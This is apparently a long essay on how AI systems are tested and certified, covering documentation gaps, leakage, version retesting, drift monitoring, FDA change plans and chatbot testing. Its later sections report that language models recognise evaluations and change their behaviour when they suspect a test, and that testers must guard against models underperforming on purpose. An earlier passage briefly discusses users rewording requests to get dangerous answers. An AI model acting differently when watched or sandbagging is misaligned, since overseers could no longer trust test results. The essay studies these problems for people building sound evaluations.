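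Many developers publish a model card, a short document that describes a model's intended use, training data, test results and limits. A datasheet does the same for a dataset. Developers fill in some parts much more often than others. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90 per cent gave evaluation metrics, but only about 60 per cent described unsuitable uses, and about 20 per cent covered interpretability. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) analysed ethical guidelines, earlier studies and ten model cards, and found that developers emphasise capabilities and reliability while neglecting explainability, fairness and the user's autonomy.

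Information about data is often missing too. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) assessed bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of what went into a model. It found that 65 per cent of Hugging Face models that linked to a research paper also named a dataset, compared with 35 per cent of those that did not link to one. The largest gaps were in the fields that correspond to a model card.

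For a certifier, the most serious omission from a model's documentation is how the developers tested the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that descriptions of limitations and evaluation procedures are notably deficient. One of those studies also found a significant gap between the performance that providers claimed and what independent users achieved. Without a description of the test procedure, a reader cannot tell from the metric alone whether it is reliable.

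These studies mostly measure whether information is present, not whether it is correct. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes a qualitative study that found developers documented ethical issues selectively. Software that drafts model cards could fill in every section without making the contents more accurate. Hugging Face also hosts many experimental models that nobody intends to certify, so the figures may be worse than they would be for high-risk products.

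Large companies have not done consistently better. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of the drop may reflect new indicators and newly included companies, but some companies had stopped disclosing facts they used to publish. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. This range suggests that companies could publish far more if they made it a priority.

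Most of the companies reported test results for their main models, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test data, so outsiders can't rule out leakage.

### Publishing the recipe and keeping the test secret

Publishing the test cases would spoil the test, because developers could train on them. But if the certifier published nothing, outsiders would have to accept the result on trust. Schweighofer and colleagues address this by including instructions for drawing samples in their domain definition, the SADD. A third party can follow these instructions to collect fresh cases and repeat the test without seeing the original ones.

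Developers can read the recipe too, but this does little harm. If they use it to collect 50,000 more photographs of nuts from the belt, their detector will probably improve on the belt as well as in the test. Knowing the actual 1,000 test photographs would help them only in the test.

A certifier could therefore release different items at different times:

| Item | When to publish it | What outsiders gain |
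|---|---|---|
| Domain definition, sampling recipe and pass mark | Before the test | They can object before anyone knows the result |
| Digital fingerprint of the test set | Before the test | They can later check that nobody exchanged the cases |
| Number of cases, results for each group and margin of error | With the certificate | They can recalculate the result for their own mix of cases |
| The test cases and the model's answers | After the certifier has stopped using them, if privacy allows | They can look for wrong labels |

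The fingerprint is a short code computed from the files. Changing a single pixel would change the code, but nobody can reconstruct the photographs from it. The recipe and the fingerprint matter even more for medical images, because the certifier may never be able to publish the cases.

A repeated test will rarely give exactly the same result. If a detector's true error rate is 3 per cent and two laboratories each test it on 1,000 fresh nuts, their measured error rates will differ by no more than about 1.5 percentage points in 95 per cent of cases. A second result of 4 per cent would not contradict a first result of 3 per cent, but 6 per cent would be good evidence that something was wrong.

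When a model scores lower on a new test set, the cause might still be hard to find. Schweighofer and colleagues mention that leading image classifiers did worse on new versions of ImageNet, a public test set, even though researchers had followed the original procedure for collecting the pictures. Developers could have adapted their models to the old pictures, or the new pictures could have been slightly harder because the procedure left some choices open. A lower score is evidence of leakage only if the procedure is precise enough to rule out the second explanation.

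The method also needs a large supply of cases that were not used in training. Suppose only 5,000 X-rays of a rare disease exist, and the developers trained their model on a random 2,500 of them. A new random sample of 1,000 would contain about 500 from the training set. The certifier could discard these and test on the rest, but only if the developers had kept a reliable record of which X-rays they used.

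## Systems that change, and systems without a fixed use

When a laboratory measures a mould detector's error rate, the result holds for the weights it tested and the nuts it sampled. By the next season, the factory may have retrained the detector, found new suppliers, or both. A certifier then has to decide how much of the old result still applies. A general-purpose chatbot is difficult to certify even before it changes, because nobody has fixed the domain in which it will be used.

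### Locked, updated and self-optimising systems

Nessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system by whether and how they change after the assessment. A locked system keeps the function that the certifier tested. Its provider may occasionally sell a new version, which needs its own assessment. An updated system regularly gets new versions from a partly or fully automatic process that people supervise, and these arrive too fast for anyone to test each one as rigorously as the first. A self-optimising system changes its own function in use as it pursues some goal. In 2023 they thought nobody was seriously considering releasing a self-optimising system.

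They designed their testing procedure for locked systems. They think it could be adapted to ensure that a system still meets its requirements after a small number of controlled updates, and they advise a new assessment after that. They don't specify how many updates are acceptable or how small each should be, and the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Two mould detectors that differ only in their random starting values can rely on different features of a nut, so an update that adds a few hundred photographs could affect a detector more than one that adds 50,000.

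Nessler and colleagues called the failure to separate the three kinds one of the biggest shortcomings of the draft AI Act. The adopted Act doesn't separate them either, but Article 43 partly addresses the problem. It requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn in use, changes don't count as substantial when the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This exemption suits planned retraining. The provider of a truly self-optimising system probably couldn't use it, because they can't say in advance what the system will become.

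The classification also assumes that a system changes only when its weights do. An agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, may save notes from one task and read them before the next. It may therefore handle the hundredth task differently from the first, even though its weights are locked. If a certifier tests the agent with no saved notes, the results cover only how it behaves when first deployed.

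### Watching the inputs when nobody has the answers

If the world changes while the model stays the same, the obvious check is to keep measuring the model's error rate. That requires correct answers, which are often slow or expensive to get. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of drug development, where each answer may require a laboratory experiment, and avoiding such experiments is often the reason for building the model.

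They suggest monitoring the inputs instead. If the correct answer to each input stays the same, the error rate can't change by more than the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions. Photographs have too many dimensions to compare directly, so a neural network first reduces each one to a short list of numbers, say 20. The monitoring software then compares this week's values for each number with those from the original test set, often using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5 per cent across 20 comparisons, the software applies the Bonferroni correction and raises an alarm only if at least one p-value is below 0.25 per cent.

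An alarm can go off even when the detector hasn't got worse. If the factory buys more of a variety that the detector handles well, the inputs shift but nobody is harmed. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore want engineers to follow an alarm by measuring the model on a fresh set of labelled cases. To find out what changed, engineers could also use a tool such as VisDiff, which uses language models to describe how two collections of images differ.

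The factory has to choose the alarm level carefully, because at 5 per cent a day it would get about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing on the belt changed, and the staff would soon stop checking them. A level of about 0.27 per cent a day would give one a year. With 100,000 photographs a day, the test will also detect differences far too small to matter. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the system is safe, because if the network that shortens the photographs discards the difference between grey and white mould, a switch from one to the other won't trigger an alarm.

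After an alarm, it may also be unclear whether the domain has shifted or the provider had only ever described part of it. Schweighofer and colleagues ask how to tell the difference, which statistics can't settle. If dusty photographs start to arrive from a paint shop, the answer could decide whether the provider or the customer is responsible for the errors.

### When the answers change

Input monitoring can't detect a change in the correct answers. Consider the program that sorts job applications. An employer that used to sell only in Austria opens an office in Milan and now needs Italian speakers. The same kinds of people apply, with the same kinds of documents, so the monitoring software reports no change. But the employer now wants many applicants whom the program rightly ranked low last year.

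The employer may never notice, because it interviews only the people the program lets through, so someone has to review the rejected applications too. Suppose 1,000 people apply each month, 200 of them are suitable, and the program rejects 800. While it works properly, it wrongly rejects 10 suitable people, and after the change it wrongly rejects 60. If recruiters read 100 randomly chosen rejected applications a month, without seeing the program's ranking, they would typically find one suitable person before the change and seven or eight after it. This would take a few days and expose a fault that input monitoring could not.

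In medicine, a system's predictions can change the outcomes later used to evaluate and retrain it. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to treat a patient early, and the patient then never develops sepsis, the useful warning will look like a false alarm in the hospital's records. Retraining the model on those records would teach it not to warn about such patients.

### Why a new version can't just retake the test

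The usual response to a shift is to retrain. Schweighofer and colleagues warn that a network trained on new data tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A detector retrained on spring deliveries may do better in April but worse again in October. The factory therefore has to test the new version on the whole domain, not just on the nuts that prompted the retraining.

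A certificate for one version of a system doesn't cover the next. The new version can be given the same test, but testing version after version until one passes makes the result invalid, because each extra test is another chance of a false pass.

Suppose a factory retrains its detector every month and releases the first version that passes. If every version is exactly at the limit, and so not good enough, a 5 per cent risk of a false pass on each test grows to 46 per cent over a year. This can happen without any dishonesty by the factory's managers, who sensibly retrain after a failure and stop when the laboratory reports a pass.

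A company that tests twelve versions of a detector differs from twelve companies that test one each, even if each version counts as a separate product. Nobody would ask the twelve companies to share a single 5 per cent risk. But the single company decides how many attempts it makes, and its customers get only the version that passed. Someone who sees that version's test report can't tell whether it was the first attempt or the twelfth. Any correction therefore depends on a complete record of failed tests. That record is process evidence, and the company has a reason to discard it.

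### Spending an error budget over several versions

Schweighofer and colleagues propose two ways to keep the total risk of a false approval at 5 per cent. In the simpler one, fixed sequence testing, each version is tested at the full 5 per cent level, but testing ends permanently after the first failure. This works because a false approval can happen only if the first inadequate version passes, and the chance of that is at most 5 per cent. But after one unlucky result, the factory could never update its detector again.

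The fallback procedure avoids this by dividing the 5 per cent among the planned versions. Suppose the factory plans three and gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their own shares are then 2.5, 1.5 and 1 per cent. A version that passes hands its whole level on to the next one, which adds it to its own share. When a version fails, its level is lost. Version 1 always takes its test at 2.5 per cent, and the rest depends on what happens:

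| Version 1 | Version 2 | Level for version 2 | Level for version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | 4% | 5% |
| Passes | Fails | 4% | 1% |
| Fails | Passes | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Fails | Fails | 1.5% | 1% |

The total chance of a false approval stays within 5 per cent. If all three versions are inadequate, the first false approval must come from version 1 at 2.5 per cent, from version 2 after one failure at 1.5 per cent, or from version 3 after two failures at 1 per cent, which add up to 5 per cent. If version 1 is good, its pass isn't an error, so the procedure can safely give its 2.5 per cent to version 2. An inadequate version 2 then has at most a 4 per cent chance of passing, and if it fails, version 3 has only its own 1 per cent, so the sum is again 5 per cent. Schweighofer and colleagues cite a general proof by Wiens and Dmitrienko (2005).

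The levels affect how many correct answers a version needs. If a classifier must be 90 per cent accurate and each version is tested on 200 fresh samples, version 1 needs 189 correct answers. Version 2 needs 188 if version 1 passed and 190 if it failed. A second version with 188 or 189 correct answers would therefore get a certificate at a company whose first version passed, but not at one whose first version failed. An engineer may find that unfair, since the two models did equally well. The difference arises because the certifier promises customers a limit on the whole series of releases. A certifier who promises less can use a simpler rule.

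The weights must add up to one, so the budget runs out unless the factory plans the number of updates in advance or gives each version half the previous version's share. With halving, the seventh version's own share is 0.04 per cent. If version 6 failed, version 7 would have to pass at that level, which could take far more nuts than the laboratory can collect. The method suits a product with a few careful releases much better than one that changes every night. Schweighofer and colleagues describe their work on updates as ongoing research.

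None of this corrects for information that leaks from the test. The fallback procedure limits how often a bad version passes by luck, but it assumes that the developers learned nothing from earlier rounds. If the laboratory uses the same 200 samples each time and reports only the score, the developers can still keep the changes that raised it and undo those that lowered it. After a few dozen rounds they have fitted the detector to those 200 samples without seeing any of them. Reporting only a pass or fail leaks less information, but still some. The safe course is to use a fresh sample for every version, which makes frequent updates difficult when mouldy nuts are rare.

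### Approving the changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, so that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't have to assess each update from scratch. The plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the maker will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker doesn't need a new submission for each significant change within it, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery (*FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*). The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes.

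The agency approves a procedure here, but it can also set numerical thresholds, because the American statute lets it set performance requirements for changes made under a plan. A company that makes software for finding lung nodules might plan to retrain it on X-rays from two more types of machine. Its plan could require a new version to find at least 92 per cent of nodules and wrongly flag at most 10 per cent of healthy patients, for each type of machine, on X-rays not used in training. If the new version meets these requirements, the company can release it. Extending the software to children would fall outside the plan and require a new submission.

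This comes closer to what Nessler and colleagues want than a certified quality management system does, because an update that misses the limit can't be released, however well documented it is. It is still weaker than an independent test of every version, because the company runs the tests and the regulator reviews most of them only on paper, before they are run. If the plan doesn't say how many attempts the company gets, or whether each attempt needs new X-rays, it allows the retesting fault. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a fallback procedure and a log of failed versions.

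Other countries may follow the American model. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has published guidance meant to align national rules on predetermined change control plans for software, according to the insurer Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

### A model that people can use for anything

A change control plan is possible for software that reads lung X-rays because the software has a defined use. But people use a general-purpose chatbot for tasks as different as drafting wills, debugging programs and asking about rashes. Its inputs are whatever users choose to enter, rather than images from a camera or X-ray machine, so it has no natural reference distribution.

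Nessler and colleagues propose testing typical first prompts. Testers could ask a random sample of users for the first message of their most recent conversation, run the model on those messages, and have experts judge whether the answers are correct and free of discrimination. The results would apply to future first messages as long as people kept asking similar things.

The restriction to first prompts makes statistical sense because a user's later messages depend on the chatbot's earlier answers. Two chatbots that start from the same question soon face different conversations, so testers can't draw a fixed sample of third or fourth messages. They could have people hold whole conversations with the model, but that costs much more and has to be repeated for each version.

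A low failure rate on typical prompts can still mean many failures. If one in 10,000 first prompts leads to a dangerous answer and the chatbot gets ten million first prompts a day, it gives 1,000 dangerous answers a day. A test on typical prompts would reveal this, but it can't measure how often somebody who wants a bad answer would get one by repeatedly rewording the request, for instance as part of a story. If each rewording had a one in 1,000 chance of success, independently of the others, somebody who made 500 attempts would have a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal.

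Nessler and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to predict what a determined user could get out of a chatbot, and they worry that legal limits on content would amount to censorship. They would therefore have the law demand only that a chatbot not produce unethical output that the user didn't want, which testers can check by random sampling. Their proposal is consistent, but the certificate wouldn't cover users who want instructions for a poison, and regulators care a great deal about those users. A certifier can hire experts to attack the model and report how many hours they needed. That is useful evidence, but it can't be turned into a failure rate.

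Much of the difficulty disappears when somebody builds a product with a definite purpose on top of the general model. An insurer's chatbot for water damage claims, for example, has a domain that testers can write down and sample from. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess medical devices that use generative AI, before and after they reach the market. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, describes the agency's framework as having two axes: how independently the device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A device that explains a leaflet to a patient would get a very different rating from one that uses the same model to order a blood test.

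But the insurer usually rents the model from another company. If that company replaces the model, the insurer has an untested system without having changed anything itself. It would need a contract that guarantees a fixed version, or at least notice of changes. Schweighofer and colleagues leave open how to preserve certified qualities when a customer adapts a model, and who is then legally responsible. They also leave to future work how to assess general models that have no specific use.

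### Right once and right every time

A single run of a test can make a system look better than it is, even when the questions are easy and the answers are clear. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find simple, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote the tasks in groups of four close variants and ran the models repeatedly.

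The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants, their average fell to about 86 per cent, with a range of 80.5 to 92.4. Some weaker models fell much further. The gap between a model's best performance on a group of tasks and its reliable performance ranged from under 8 to 80 percentage points. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

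Suppose two models each get 97 per cent of tasks right on a single try. The first always fails the same 3 tasks out of 100, while the second fails each task 3 per cent of the time. If they must get a task right four times in a row, the first still manages 97 tasks, but the second manages only about 89. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first model, but they can't predict when the second will fail. An ordinary test report, with one run per task, doesn't give a certifier enough information to distinguish the two.

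For each group, Kelly and colleagues started from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, and they chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. Because they deliberately selected weak spots, the tests can find faults, but these percentages don't show how common those faults are in ordinary use. They published about a fifth of the prompts and withheld the rest, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

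The exam also covers only single questions, not the multi-step tasks that agents carry out, where inconsistency does more damage. An agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 67 per cent of the time, if the errors are independent. The agent may correct a mistake or carry it into later steps, so testers have to judge the finished task as well as the steps.

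### Models that suspect a test

All the tests described so far assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it. A mould detector has no means of behaving differently, but advanced language models can increasingly recognise an evaluation and alter their behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this evaluation awareness and describes it as a key issue for model evaluations generally.

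AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, presents results from tests before release. In 96 per cent of runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone within months from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

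A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that possibility. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) discusses a figure from Anthropic that comes closer to measuring whether models act on it. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal state, and a judge model scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It had done so in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. OpenAI states that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations that rely on watching what models do.

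Suppose, as a worst case, that an agent never misuses a password when it suspects a test, but does so in 2 per cent of other runs. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of the laboratory's runs, only 40 runs in 1,000 can reveal the fault, and there is a 45 per cent chance that none of them does. The laboratory would then report 1,000 runs without a failure, which would normally support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. The 40 informative runs support only a rate below about 7 per cent. Each further run of the same kind would help very little, because only 4 per cent of them would be informative. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this agent, but a certifier would have to rule it out.

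An investigator could in principle have found Volkswagen's test-detecting software by reading the code. Training can also cause a language model to behave differently in tests than in use, without anybody intending it, and no line of code contains that difference.

Testers can partly solve this problem by replaying a random sample of real first prompts from ordinary users, so that the test resembles normal use. This works for everyday questions but not for rare and dangerous situations, such as an agent coming across the password to a power station, because testers have to invent those, and invented situations tend to look artificial. Testers can make them more realistic, or compare runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. The comparison would at least show how far to trust the overall result.

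Developers then have to support their claims with more than test scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from numbered claims, much as an assurance case does. The claims concern what Anthropic's models can do covertly, how the training processes might have gone wrong and what the safeguards would catch. One limitation the report lists is that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

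### Whether the EU's code of practice relies on process for these reasons

The AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps providers of these models comply. The code's chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Most of that chapter is about procedure. Providers write a safety framework, identify and analyse risks, decide whether the risks are acceptable, assign responsibilities, report to the EU's AI Office and notify it of serious incidents. The code sets no maximum failure rate, and providers choose their own criteria for an acceptable risk.

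Alongside its procedural requirements, the document requires providers to evaluate their models, in many cases with independent outside evaluators, and to use methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. These evaluations provide functional evidence of what a model can be made to do, but they don't measure how often it fails in a defined domain.

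The lack of a domain would be a good reason for this design. Without a population of uses to sample from, a European regulator couldn't turn "at most one failure in 10,000" into a test. The code also addresses deception, which fits the problem of models that recognise tests. But there are simpler explanations. The Act defines these obligations as things a provider must do, such as assessing and mitigating risks, and the code had to follow it. Experts also disagreed about which thresholds to set, and any number would soon have been out of date. The difficulties of testing probably contributed, but the code's structure alone doesn't show that they were decisive.

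An insurer that builds its claims chatbot on such a model can learn from the provider's compliance with the code that somebody looked for severe risks and that there is a plan for incidents. Compliance doesn't show how often the chatbot will misjudge a claim for a burst pipe, so the insurer has to measure that itself, on its own customers' claims, each time the underlying model changes.
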